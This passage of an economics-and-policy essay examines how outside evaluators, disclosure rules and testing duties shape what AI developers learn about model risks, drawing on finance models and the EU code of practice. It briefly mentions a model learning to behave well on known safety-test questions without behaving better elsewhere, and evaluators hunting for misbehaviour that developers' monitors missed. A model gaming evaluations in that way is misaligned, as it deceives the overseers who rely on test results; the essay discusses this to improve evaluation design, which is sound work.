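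*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to examine whether American share returns reflected companies' exposure to different AI risks. It found consistent evidence of this only for misinformation. The study measures reactions to broad themes in the news, so it doesn't show whether traders would detect a flaw in one developer's model. Still, it gives little reason to expect share prices to reveal most AI dangers.

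Shareholders would also struggle to force Anthropic to act on a warning. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This arrangement doesn't rule out the effect, because in the feedback models managers only need to learn from the price. Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure over the pace of training and deployment. He could keep that promise and still treat a sharp fall in the share price as a reason to reconsider a plan.

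### What changes when evaluators replace traders

Nobody appears to have applied these three models to AI evaluation, so saying which of their results carry over takes some inference. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that there is much scope for game-theoretic models of AI evaluations, but warns that an abstract model can omit something important and mislead people who take it at face value.

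Related work addresses different questions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies companies' spending on safety, but treats safety as an abstract quantity rather than something outsiders must discover. *Both eyes open* (2023) models markets for private regulators of AI companies. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) and *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) examine AI systems as traders.

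The closest work is probably *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which simulates six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Published scores influence funding and consumers' choices, and developers adjust their spending in response. Keeping a benchmark's contents private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but moved them further away on a few. Dave and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. They vary how the evaluator designs its tests, but don't examine whether testing is worth the cost to the evaluator.

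Unlike the traders in the market models, evaluators earn grants, fees or reputation instead of trading profits. They often gain by publishing what they know, whereas a trader has to hide it until she has traded. But once a report is public, customers and rival developers can use it for free, so they have little reason to pay for the research. This is another form of Grossman and Stiglitz's problem, and it means evaluators need funding or recognition that does not depend on selling their findings.

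Third-party evaluators also need access to the model and the developer's consent, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. By contrast, anyone with money can research a listed company from public sources and sell its shares, even if its managers object. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders keep doing research until it no longer pays. A developer can stop evaluators well before that point, even if more testing would be worth its cost.

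Finally, no price combines the evaluators' findings, so someone has to weigh them against each other. Evaluators can, however, explain their conclusions. Hewlett-Packard's managers could see from the share price that investors disliked the Compaq deal, but not why. US CAISI could tell OpenAI which flaws in ChatGPT Agent it had combined and how the attack worked, which is much more useful to an engineer than a falling price.

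### Which results survive?

An evaluator who works for reputation has an incentive similar to that of the traders in Dow and colleagues' model. A report on a widely used model may attract many readers, while a report on a cancelled model may attract almost none. The evaluator would then prefer to test models that are almost certain to be released, although the findings might be more useful for a model whose release is in doubt.

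A fee weakens this preference. In the earlier example, research cost 10 and was worth only 4 at q = 0.2. A fee of 6, paid to the evaluator whatever the developer decided, would cover the difference. Research on a cancelled AI model can also keep some of its value, because the developer may use the model internally or build a successor with the same flaw.

The desire to prevent harm can have the opposite effect on evaluators. The traders in these models care only about profit, but many people who test AI systems want to make them safer. They would have little reason to run a test that could change neither the release nor the safeguards, however many people read about it. If this motive is strong enough, they will focus on decisions that are still open, which is where Dow and colleagues find information most valuable. The conclusion that firms attract more research by investing too much would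 then not hold for AI, because a developer that ignored every warning would discourage these evaluators.

Self-reinforcing research and sudden collapse seem less likely to carry over to AI evaluation. They arise when a firm will not proceed without good news from outsiders, but AI developers can usually release a model without outside approval. If release is the default, more outside testing makes a delay more likely, so evaluators who are rewarded only after a release have less reason to add tests.

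If a law required favourable outside evidence before each release, the default would be not to release. An evaluator who depended on reputation might then wait for others to commit before starting, since one favourable report might not be enough for approval. Guaranteed fees would largely remove this problem.

### Flaws that developers fix quietly

Edmans and colleagues' result suggests that evaluators might get too little reward for finding flaws that developers then fix. However, a trader who has sold a firm's shares loses from a fix because it makes the firm more valuable, whereas an evaluator loses only if the fix keeps the finding out of public view.

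OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws quickly, but it also described them publicly and credited US CAISI. The quick fix probably helped CAISI's reputation by showing that its work had an effect. METR, in contrast, wrote private reports for the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. If one of them fixed a problem because of its report, the public had no way to credit METR.

Suppose an evaluator gets a reputational benefit of 20 if its finding becomes public and nothing otherwise. If a developer publishes only one in five of the flaws it fixes, finding a flaw it will fix is worth 4 on average. An evaluator with costs of 10 and no other reward would look elsewhere, perhaps for weaknesses the developer can't easily fix or for mistakes in its published risk reports. The flaws that are easiest to fix would then get too little outside attention. This prediction is plausible, but testing it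 would require data on how often developers fix flaws without publishing them and what evaluators choose to look for.

Unlike traders in the model, evaluators can often get around the problem by proving a finding directly, for example by giving the developer a jailbreak to try. The developer can then pay for the finding without publishing it. A government institute with a fixed budget also has less need for public credit each time it finds a flaw. Quiet fixes are therefore most likely to discourage unpaid researchers and nonprofits whose donors judge them by their published results.

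A dangerous flaw usually makes a more striking report than a clean result, so evaluators who seek attention may have too little reason to confirm that a safeguard works. The market's bias against bad news therefore also doesn't carry over directly to AI evaluation, where it applies mainly when the developer can keep bad news private.

That secrecy can also leave other developers exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that risks in one foundation model often carry over to others, and calls for better ways to tell everyone affected about a vulnerability. A trader who discovered a flaw shared by three listed companies could trade the shares of all three, but an evaluator who reported such a flaw privately to one developer might earn nothing for the report's value to the other two, which might never learn of the flaw.

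## Does sharing what insiders know reduce what outsiders find out?

A manager can learn from her company's share price only if it reflects information she doesn't already have. If traders spend a month working out last quarter's sales, the price may become more accurate, but the manager learns nothing because she already knew the figure. Likewise, an AI developer gains little when an evaluator reruns a benchmark whose result its staff already trust. How much a developer learns from outsiders therefore depends on what they study as well as how much, and the developer can influence what they study through what it shares with them.

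### Whose information is in the price?

In *The source of information in prices and investment-price sensitivity*, Edmans, Jayaraman and Schneemeier (2017) distinguish the total amount of information in a share price from the part that is new to the manager. To separate the two, they studied what happened when countries began to enforce their insider-trading laws.

When insider-trading laws aren't enforced, insiders trade on what they know. Their trades move the price to reflect that information, which leaves outsiders less chance to profit from research. When enforcement deters insiders, outsiders face less competition and have more reason to investigate. The price then reflects less inside information and more outside information, but the total amount of information in it may rise, fall or stay the same.

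Edmans and colleagues studied 27 countries that began enforcing insider-trading laws at different times. They measured how strongly firms' investment responded to Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. If managers learn from share prices, investment should respond more to q when prices contain more information that managers don't already have. Enforcement raised this sensitivity by 38%, even after controlling for the total amount of information in prices. The effect was stronger in emerging countries, where earlier research had found that more analysts followed companies after enforcement, although prices were no more informative overall.

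Countries choose when to enforce their insider-trading laws, and some may have reformed their financial systems or corporate governance at the same time. Such reforms could have made firms respond faster to any sign of a good opportunity, including cash flow. But investment did not become more sensitive to cash flow, and announcing an insider-trading law without enforcing it had no effect. These checks make it more likely that managers were learning from outsiders, though they can't rule out that another reform was the cause.

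### Sharing what the firm already knows

*Good disclosure, bad disclosure* (Goldstein and Yang, 2019) models a company whose profits depend on two independent factors. In the main example, these are the quality of its products and its competition. Creditors deciding how much to lend know the product quality but little about the competition, while traders have some private information about both. They trade a single share whose value depends on both factors, so its price reflects both kinds of information. Because the creditors know the product quality, they can subtract its effect from the price and learn something about the competition, though only imprecisely, because some people trade for unrelated reasons.

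If someone publishes better information about product quality, traders rely on it instead of their own estimates. Their trades then depend relatively more on what they know about competition, so creditors learn more about competition from the share price. This effect reinforces itself because the creditors' lending then responds more to competition, which makes the share's value depend on it more and gives traders more reason to use what they know about it.

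Publishing information about competition has the opposite effect on trading. Creditors learn directly from the publication, but traders put less weight on their own knowledge of competition, so creditors learn less about it from the price. The table shows the net effect, calculated from Goldstein and Yang's formula for a very liquid market. Information is measured by precision, the inverse of a signal's variance, so a less noisy signal has higher precision. The quiet market has little unrelated trading, and the noisy market has much more.

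| Published about competition | Learned from price (quiet market) | Total (quiet market) | Learned from price (noisy market) | Total (noisy market) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 | under 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 7.3 | under 0.1 | 7.0 |

In the quiet market, publishing information about competition leaves creditors worse informed than publishing nothing, until its precision reaches about 6.3. In the noisy market, creditors had little information to lose. Publishing information about product quality always helps in this setting. In the quiet market, with nothing published about competition, raising the precision of the product quality information from 0 to 4 nearly doubles what creditors learn about competition from the price, from 4.5 to 8.9.

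Goldstein and Yang apply this to bank stress tests, in which regulators estimate whether a bank could survive a crisis. They expect publishing the results to backfire only if creditors know little about the subject being tested, the results are noisy and the market would otherwise do a good job of combining what traders know. A bank's links to other banks might meet all three conditions, but the quality of its loans probably would not, because creditors already know a lot about loan quality.

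Disclosure changes how much the decision-maker learns from the price only if traders have more than one piece of private information. The effects are stronger in an extension where traders pay for their information. Traders research competition less when information about it is published, and more when information about product quality is published. The extension relies on numerical examples, but the pattern held for many different values.

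For an AI developer, product quality might correspond to its training methods and its scores on established benchmarks, and competition to how criminals would combine its model with other tools. Sharing benchmark scores could free evaluators to study this criminal use, but sharing a rough internal guess about it could make that work seem less necessary.

The developer also learns nothing directly from publishing its own guess, so the guess affects its knowledge only by changing what outsiders do. But regulators can also be the decision-makers in this model, as Jiang points out about bank supervision in *Module 2*, and a regulator does learn directly from the guess. The same disclosure could therefore inform a regulator while reducing what the developer learns from outsiders.

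One part of the theory does not apply here, because evaluators can report on hacking and biology separately. A developer that shares a hacking result therefore does not make a biology report easier to interpret. Sharing the result can still affect what evaluators work on, because they have limited time and get little credit for repeating a known result. But an evaluator whose contract covers only hacking can't switch to biology, however much the developer shares.

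### What happened when company filings went online

Evidence from American companies suggests that sharing inside information can reduce outside research. Until the early 1990s, an investor who wanted a company's official filings usually had to wait for reports by post, pay a data vendor or visit a public reading room in Washington, New York or Chicago. Between April 1993 and May 1996, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, moved companies to EDGAR, a free online system, in ten groups. EDGAR made the filings much cheaper for investors to get, but gave managers no new information about their own companies.

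*More is Less* (Bird, Karolyi and colleagues, 2021) used the staggered introduction to compare companies before and after they joined, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for yearly changes in each industry. After a company joined, its investment became 36.9% less sensitive to q. Bird and colleagues conclude that investors were doing less research into things managers did not know. The drop in sensitivity came mainly from companies with liquid shares. Investors can hide their trades more easily in such shares, so they have more to gain from research and more research to cut back.

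Another of their checks is harder to interpret. They found a larger drop in industries with many competitors, where they expected managers to depend more on outside information. Edmans and colleagues expected the opposite, because a manager with many rivals can learn by watching them. In emerging countries, Edmans and colleagues found an effect only in concentrated industries. If both patterns are real, concentration is a poor guide to how much managers learn from prices.

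Goldstein, Yang and Zuo (2020), in *The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies*, also studied EDGAR's introduction. They first found a 21% drop in sensitivity, but it did not hold up once they allowed for trends in sensitivity. They suggest that the number of controls may have weakened the test, or that the drop was part of a longer trend. The evidence that EDGAR crowded out outside research is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the 36.9% figure alone implies.

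They also found that investment rose by 9% relative to its average, and return on assets rose by about 0.2 percentage points, or 12% of its average. They attribute these gains to easier access to equity finance and to investors monitoring managers more closely. The gains were concentrated in companies with low market values relative to their book values, while the drop in sensitivity appeared only in companies with high ones. Even if EDGAR reduced what some managers learned from prices, companies were not necessarily worse off overall.

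### Raw material and finished answers

EDGAR published what managers already knew. In Goldstein and Yang's model, this should lead investors to research what managers did not know, because everyone receives the published information ready to use and traders have less to gain from studying the same subject themselves. Bird and colleagues predict the opposite because they assume that EDGAR made managers' information easier to acquire but still worth acquiring, so research into what managers did not know became less attractive by comparison. Their assumption seems to fit company filings better, since even professional investors can find filings hard to interpret.

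Suppose an analyst can earn $10 an hour by studying either a company's filings or its market. If online access lets her get through filings twice as fast, she earns $20 an hour from them and stops studying the market. If everyone can instead read a public summary of what the filings mean, she earns almost nothing from them and switches to studying the market.

An AI developer can share either kind of material. A well-supported conclusion gives an evaluator a reason to move on to another question, while a million internal transcripts could occupy the evaluator's whole visit. But while managers know what is in their company's filings, a developer may never have read most of its transcripts. The fourth incident that Anthropic found last summer was in its own records. So an evaluator who spends a whole visit on internal material may still find things that nobody inside the company knows.

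### How much sharing is too much?

Aoyagi argues in *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* that public information can encourage private research up to a point and then discourage it. In this model, a trader decides how precise a private signal to buy. The market makers who set the price raise it when buying is heavy, because heavy buying may reflect good news. This makes it harder for the trader to profit from what she knows.

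A public signal reduces the trader's information advantage over the market makers, which makes research less valuable. But it also leads the market makers to rely less on her orders, so she can trade more before the price moves against her. The second effect can dominate when little information is public, and the first dominates when a lot is. The trader's demand for private information therefore rises and then falls as public information improves.

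The model's profit formula shows that a trader whose signal has a precision of 4 gains most from a small improvement in it when the information everyone shares has a precision of 2. The same improvement is worth 77% as much when the shared information has a precision of 0.5, and 71% as much when it has a precision of 8. A firm that sells research can take advantage of this by giving some away. Aoyagi finds that the free research should be at most half as precise as the research for sale.

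In most older models, public information discourages research, partly because of the assumption that each trader is too small to move the price. Empirical results are mixed, and Aoyagi cites studies in each direction.

Evaluators don't face market makers, so this mechanism does not apply to them. The "mosaic" models that Aoyagi mentions are a closer match, because in them better private information helps a trader interpret public information. For example, OpenAI's answers to METR's checklist became more useful alongside METR's own tests of GPT-5. It is still plausible that disclosure has a hump-shaped effect on what evaluators find, since a little context helps an evaluator decide where to look and a complete account may leave little to find. But we can't infer from finance where the peak would be.

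People's response to shared information also depends on whether they want to act alike. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) models many people who receive a public signal and can buy more information, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty it removes, before each chooses an action. A better public signal reduces the total amount of information if and only if the actions are strategic complements, meaning that each person has more reason to raise their own action when others raise theirs.

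If people don't care what the others do, public information replaces private information one for one. Someone who would have gathered three bits of information, and is given one, gathers two. But if people want to match each other, the public signal is more valuable because it also helps them predict what the others will do. They give up more than one bit of private information for each public bit, and end up knowing less in total.

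Everyone may still be better off, because they spend less on information. In Ui's model it is never best to publish nothing.

For AI evaluators, the relevant action is the conclusion they report. An evaluator who fears being the only one to call a model dangerous has a reason to match the others, and they can all do so by agreeing with a developer's reassuring result. An evaluator who earns credit for finding what others missed has the opposite incentive. A developer's results are therefore most likely to reduce the total amount learned if they go to several evaluators who are reluctant to stand out. Exact one-for-one replacement is unlikely in practice because an evaluator usually can't run only part of an uplift study.

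### Before, after or never?

Evaluators differ in when they use the developer's information. METR tested GPT-5 and then asked OpenAI for information that would help it interpret the results. The assessors of gpt-oss started with OpenAI's methods and results because their job was to review them. METR likewise had to see Anthropic's staff survey to find its flaws. A poor internal result may also attract more scrutiny, as that survey did.

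Deciding what to share is harder when an evaluator makes its own measurement. Knowing the first answer could influence a second tester, as in most of the hospital double checks. An evaluator who knows that the developer found no danger may stop looking too soon or explain away a worrying result. But one who knows nothing about the developer's work may waste days on a faulty test or fail to get the model to show what it can do.

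An invented example shows how much each problem could matter. The developer's own test gives the wrong answer for 20 of 100 models. An evaluator with no information from the developer is right 80% of the time, whether or not the developer is right. Context about how to test the model raises this to 90%. But if the evaluator also sees the developer's answer, it switches to that answer in half of the cases where the two disagree.

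| What the evaluator sees first | Developer's errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| Context only | 18 | 8 |
| Context and the developer's answer | 9 | 4 |

Seeing the developer's answer halves the number of errors the evaluator catches and the number of false alarms. The reduction in false alarms would matter if each one led to an expensive delay. For catching errors alone, seeing both would beat working blind only if the evaluator deferred to the developer in fewer than one in nine disagreements.

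Giving evaluators context but not the developer's results works better on both counts than giving them neither, and developers can often share one without the other. They can tell an evaluator which prompts and software tools get the best performance from the model, which safeguards are switched on and which earlier tests proved unreliable, while withholding the scores. The separation isn't perfect because some context hints at the results. For example, a warning that the model scores too high on a test for the test to be useful reveals roughly how the model did.

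The evaluator can then record its findings before the two sides exchange results. In the example, an evaluator with only context would disagree with the developer about 26 models, and the developer would be wrong about 18 of them. After the exchange, both sides know which cases to re-examine, so they can correct many of the false alarms without losing the errors the evaluator caught.

Delaying the release of the developer's results protects the evaluator's judgement but may not protect its effort. In both Goldstein and Yang's extension and Aoyagi's model, traders choose how much to research before the public information comes out, but they already know how good it will be, and this changes their choice. An evaluator who expects the developer's full results next week could also do less work this week. Requiring the evaluator to write down its findings before the exchange helps, especially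 if it must also show how thoroughly it tested.

Never sharing the results keeps the evaluator's work independent, but leaves both sides unable to explain a disagreement. The cause might be a bug the developer has found in its own test, or an ability the evaluator failed to draw out. The evaluator is also more likely to repeat work the developer has already done well. Complete secrecy makes the most sense for a narrow replication, where a decision-maker wants to know only whether a second tester gets the same number.

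SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, which left little time to test the model blind and then compare results. An evaluator with so little time may do better to see the developer's results first and work on a question they don't answer. Similarly, knowing what OpenAI's tests and monitors caught should help METR in its search for misbehaviour they missed.

### Keeping the test from the developer

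Evaluators can also withhold information from developers. If a developer knows the test questions in advance, it may train on them, perhaps by accident, and the model's score will then overstate its abilities. In a safety test, the model might learn to behave well on the questions without behaving better elsewhere. Private questions, like OpenAI's set of V8 flaws for Astra, reduce both risks.

A private test set mainly keeps the developer from influencing the result, while blind testing, in which the evaluator doesn't know the developer's earlier result, guards against the evaluator's own expectations. An evaluator can use both methods or only one. An evaluator with secret questions may still be swayed by the developer's result, and a blind evaluator may be using questions the model has already seen.

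Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. If only an outside evaluator could see a misconfigured test, like the one behind Astra's revised health scores, the developer might not be able to tell whether its model or the test caused the problem.

As a compromise, the evaluator can show the developer a few sample questions and the scoring rules before the test, then release the questions the model failed after recording the result. The developer can then check the failures and fix the model. The evaluator has to replace the released questions before testing the next model, which is expensive when experts write them by hand.

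## Do duties to disclose results discourage developers from testing?

A developer that can choose which test results to share may withhold bad ones, so lawmakers might require it to publish its results. But a developer can disclose only what it knows. If it expects a test to go badly and would have to publish the result, it may prefer not to run the test, a choice known as strategic ignorance.

### Why ignorance can pay

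In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded that, paradoxically, a seller that can test its own product will fail to test and disclose only if the law makes disclosure mandatory. Their model assumes that testing is free, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) note in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*.

For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or flawed. Buyers pay 10 for a product they know is safe, 4 for one they know is flawed, and 7 if they think the seller knows no more than they do.

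| Disclosure rule | What buyers think silence means | Price if silent | Average income with a test | Income without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | No test | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Voluntary | No test | 7 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Voluntary | A bad result | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Under the mandatory rule, silence can only mean that the seller hasn't tested, because it would have to publish any result. A test leads to a price of 10 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 7. The seller would also get 7 without testing, so even a tiny testing cost would deter it from testing.

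Under the voluntary rule, a seller can test in secret, publish a good result and hide a bad one. If buyers still paid 7 when a seller published nothing, this would earn 8.5 on average, so every seller would do it. Buyers would then realise that silence means a bad result and pay only 4. A seller that skipped testing would be certain to get only 4, so every seller still tests.

Sellers may even prefer the mandatory rule. If a test costs 1, they all still test under the voluntary rule and keep 6 on average. Under the mandatory rule, they skip the test and keep 7, because buyers no longer have a reason to suspect them of hiding a bad result.

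### How buyers read silence

If buyers know that a seller has tested, a bad result is hard to hide. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) describe a process called unraveling. The seller with the best product publishes its result to stand out. Buyers then think less of the sellers still silent, so the next best publishes too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. In theory, this makes a disclosure law unnecessary.

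But unraveling depends on strong assumptions. Sellers must know their own quality and be able to disclose it for free, and buyers must notice when a seller discloses nothing and interpret that correctly. Restaurants, for example, have not usually displayed their hygiene reports until a rule required it. Dranove and Jin also suggest that patients may keep believing their hospital is above average even when it publishes no score.

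If buyers don't know whether a seller has tested, a seller with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* calls this "pooling". *Test Design* gives the example of a PhD candidate who submits a paper to a journal before looking for an academic job. She will tell employers if the journal invites her to revise and resubmit, but if it rejects the paper, she can stay silent, and employers can't tell her apart from someone who never submitted one.

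Similarly, if a system card contains no result for some danger, the developer may not have tested for it, or may have tested and left out the result. An outsider could ask which it was. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that if the law requires a seller to answer such a question truthfully, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. Such a law would expose developers that hide bad results, but it would also let a developer that hasn't tested prove that it isn't hiding one. In the example above, that developer could then charge 7 instead of 4, and would lose its reason to test.

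### When testing costs money

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that don't know how much harm their products cause and have to pay for tests to find out. Each firm makes a different product, and the cost of testing varies from firm to firm. Consumers know how risky such products are in general, but can't see whether a particular firm has tested. A firm can prove its result, for example by having an independent body confirm it. The state can discover, at least sometimes, whether a firm has information it should have disclosed. In the basic model, firms don't pay for the harm their products cause.

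Mandatory disclosure always makes testing less valuable to a firm. A firm that tests can't hide a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test does better than it would under voluntary disclosure, because consumers no longer suspect it of hiding one.

In one of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical examples, nine in ten consumers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. Production is free. The product causes its user an expected harm of either 4 or 6, and a firm can run a test to find out which. The test costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the others. There is a 75% chance that the harm is 6, so an untested product causes an average harm of 5.5.

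Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that hasn't tested can sell only to the consumers who value the product at 7. It charges them 1.5 and earns 0.15 per potential customer. If it tests and finds a harm of 4, it can sell to everyone at a price of 1 and earn 1. If it finds a harm of 6, it can sell to only one in ten and earns 0.1. A firm that tests therefore earns 0.325 on average before paying for the test, 0.175 more than a firm that doesn't. The cheapest test costs 0.2, so no firm tests.

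Under voluntary disclosure, consumers can't tell whether a firm that publishes no result hasn't tested or is hiding a harm of 6. They put such a firm's expected harm at 5.71, so it earns only 0.129. A firm that tests earns 0.346 on average, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Firms with cheap tests choose to test because the gain of almost 0.22 exceeds the cost.

The table compares this example with another in which the chance of the greater harm is only 20%. Welfare per potential customer is consumers' benefit minus harm and testing costs.

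| Chance that harm is 6 | Disclosure rule | Who tests | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Mandatory | Nobody | 0.150 |
| 75% | Voluntary | Firms with cheap tests | 0.163 |
| 20% | Mandatory | Firms with cheap tests | 0.79 |
| 20% | Voluntary | Firms with cheap tests | 0.70 |

In the riskier market, voluntary disclosure is slightly better because some firms discover that their product is less harmful and can sell it to more people. Hiding bad results does little damage because most consumers avoid all firms that disclose nothing. In the safer market, mandatory disclosure is better. The same firms test under both rules, but most consumers are willing to buy from a firm that discloses nothing, and some of them unknowingly buy the more harmful product.

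AI models probably resemble the safer market in this respect, because people often use them without seeing any test results. A disclosure duty is therefore more valuable for AI than the first example suggests, provided developers still test.

More testing isn't always better for society. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. According to Bar-Gill and Porat, this result assumes that the seller has all the bargaining power. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm usually captures only part of the benefit of its test. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth half as much to the firm as to society. AI safety testing seems closer to Polinsky and Shavell's model,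 since many of the people it protects pay the developer nothing.

### What is different about an AI developer?

In both numerical examples, the people who might be harmed are the ones deciding whether to buy. But the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon need not be customers of the developer whose model helped the attacker. Customers may then pay little extra for a model that passes a safety test, and a bad result may hurt the developer mainly through regulators, courts and the press. The effect of a disclosure duty therefore depends heavily on how these institutions respond to a bad result.

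A developer can also fix its model, whereas Polinsky and Shavell's firms can only change their prices. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a homeowner who suspects there is water under her house and could hire a surveyor before selling it. In their basic model, only the buyer can do the repairs, so a survey is a waste of money if it is useful only for deciding on repairs and the seller can hide bad news. If she can do repairs herself before the sale, the extra surveys that voluntary disclosure encourages become more useful. An AI developer can similarly strengthen a safeguard before release, so even a test result it keeps secret may prevent harm.

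If homeowners must disclose survey results, owners who think their houses are sound have the strongest reason to hire a surveyor, because a good result would distinguish their houses from others. An owner who suspects water damage would rather skip the survey and let buyers assume that her house is average. AI developers also get early hints about their models, for example from odd behaviour during training. A disclosure duty could therefore discourage testing most where those hints are worst and a test would be most useful.

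Strict liability can reduce the problem by making a firm pay for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers then don't need to know the risk because they expect full compensation, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The firm still has a reason to test, because it pays for the harm and can set its price accordingly. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Firms in the model take enough care to avoid paying, so the results are the same as without liability. But a catastrophe could cost more than an AI developer owns, so even strict liability might not make it pay in full.

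### How an outside evaluator changes the decision

A developer has less reason to avoid testing if an outsider is likely to find its system's flaws anyway. As in the earlier model of free-riding and discipline, this effect depends on how much the developer loses when an outsider finds a flaw. Under a disclosure duty, the developer also loses when it finds a flaw itself.

Suppose a model has a serious flaw with probability 1/2, and the developer can run a test that costs 1 and always finds the flaw. Fixing a flaw costs 2 if the developer can do it quietly and 5 if it must also disclose the flaw. A flaw that nobody finds before release costs the developer 6 on average, and one that an outsider publishes costs it 10. In the table, the gain from testing is half the difference between the cost of a flaw the developer misses and the cost of one it finds, since the flaw exists half the time.

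| Situation | Cost if the developer doesn't look | Cost if it finds the flaw | Gain before paying for the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure duty, no outsider | 6 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Disclosure duty, no outsider | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | No |
| Disclosure duty, outsider finds half of flaws and publishes them | 8 | 5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Disclosure duty on the developer's own tests only, outsider finds half of flaws but can't publish them | 4 | 5 | −0.5 | No |
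| Disclosure duty with protection for flaws the developer reports | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | Yes |

With these numbers, the disclosure duty alone stops the developer from testing. If an outsider also finds and publishes half of all flaws, the developer does test. But if the developer can refuse the outsider access, the second row applies again and the developer stops testing.

The developer has even less reason to test in the fourth row, where the outsider reports flaws privately and the developer fixes them at a cost of 2 without telling anyone. It would have to disclose the same flaws if its own staff found them, so it does better by leaving the search to the outsider. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the duty cover everything the developer knows, including what outsiders tell it. In the example, that would raise the gain from testing only to 0.25, because disclosing the outsider's finding would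 cost the developer 5, the same as disclosing its own. The developer tests only if exposure by someone else costs it considerably more than reporting its own finding.

### Keeping developers testing

The most direct remedy is a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that a government that could perfectly control how much information firms gathered should require them to disclose it. In practice, regulators don't know enough to specify every useful test. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't require a durability test for the brake cables. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic its smoke is. Lawmakers could likewise require AI developers to test for known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but would struggle to specify a search for dangers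 nobody has thought of.

A testing duty can also distort what companies work on. Dranove and Jin describe research finding that mandatory disclosure about one aspect of quality can lead firms to neglect others. They also note that report cards may encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improves their scores but not their care. An AI developer could similarly focus on the abilities it must report and neglect the rest.

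Another approach is to protect developers that report flaws in good faith. In the table, protection lowers the cost of a self-reported flaw from 5 to 3, perhaps through lower penalties or confidential reporting to a regulator, and the developer then tests without any outsider. The protection should reward developers for finding a flaw rather than excuse the flaw itself, or they might become less careful to avoid creating flaws. It should also end if a developer doesn't fix a flaw it has found.

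Delaying disclosure can also soften the duty. Bar-Gill and Porat propose requiring sellers to reveal what they know only after the buyer has signed the contract. Sellers then have more reason to investigate than if they had to disclose before the sale, but less than if they could stay silent. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be to publish a flaw after the developer has fixed it. Waiting until after the release of a dangerous model would make much less sense, because the model might already have harmed the public.

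Independent testing avoids the problem of strategic ignorance, since the developer doesn't decide whether the test takes place. But it can displace other testing. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, study firms that test rivals' products, hoping to get those products banned from sale. When a regulator also tests, competitors test less, and firms may make less effort to comply with the standard. Plambeck and Taylor find that the regulator can do better by only verifying evidence from competitors, especially in industries with a moderate number of strong, high-quality brands.

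Several frontier AI developers have strong brands, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's public models. But they did so by agreement, and neither could have blocked the other's release. A government that relied on rivals' tests would also learn little about unreleased models, which competitors normally can't test.

The choice of test matters under all of these remedies. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, show that sellers who choose their own tests tend to prefer simple pass/fail ones. A regulator could make the information more useful by raising the standard for a pass. A developer that only has to publish whether its model crossed a danger threshold may comply without learning how close the model came. Requiring developers to publish the score and the testing method would make that harder.

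### What the rules require

Laws and codes for frontier AI combine these duties in different ways. The European Union comes closest to imposing a duty to test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate the risks those models pose. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models pose "systemic risk".

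Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, according to the overview *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They can't do this while remaining ignorant of the risk. An early draft of the code asked for enough independent expert testing by the AI Office and suitable third parties before deployment, The Decoder reported.

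The final code has two exceptions to external evaluation, and each can affect a developer's incentive to learn about its models. One exception covers models that are "similarly safe" to an existing model, which depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. This status can also exempt a developer from publishing a summary of its safety framework and model report, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer that qualifies has a reason not to run a new test that might reveal a difference between the two models. The AI Office could counter this by asking what the developer did to look for differences.

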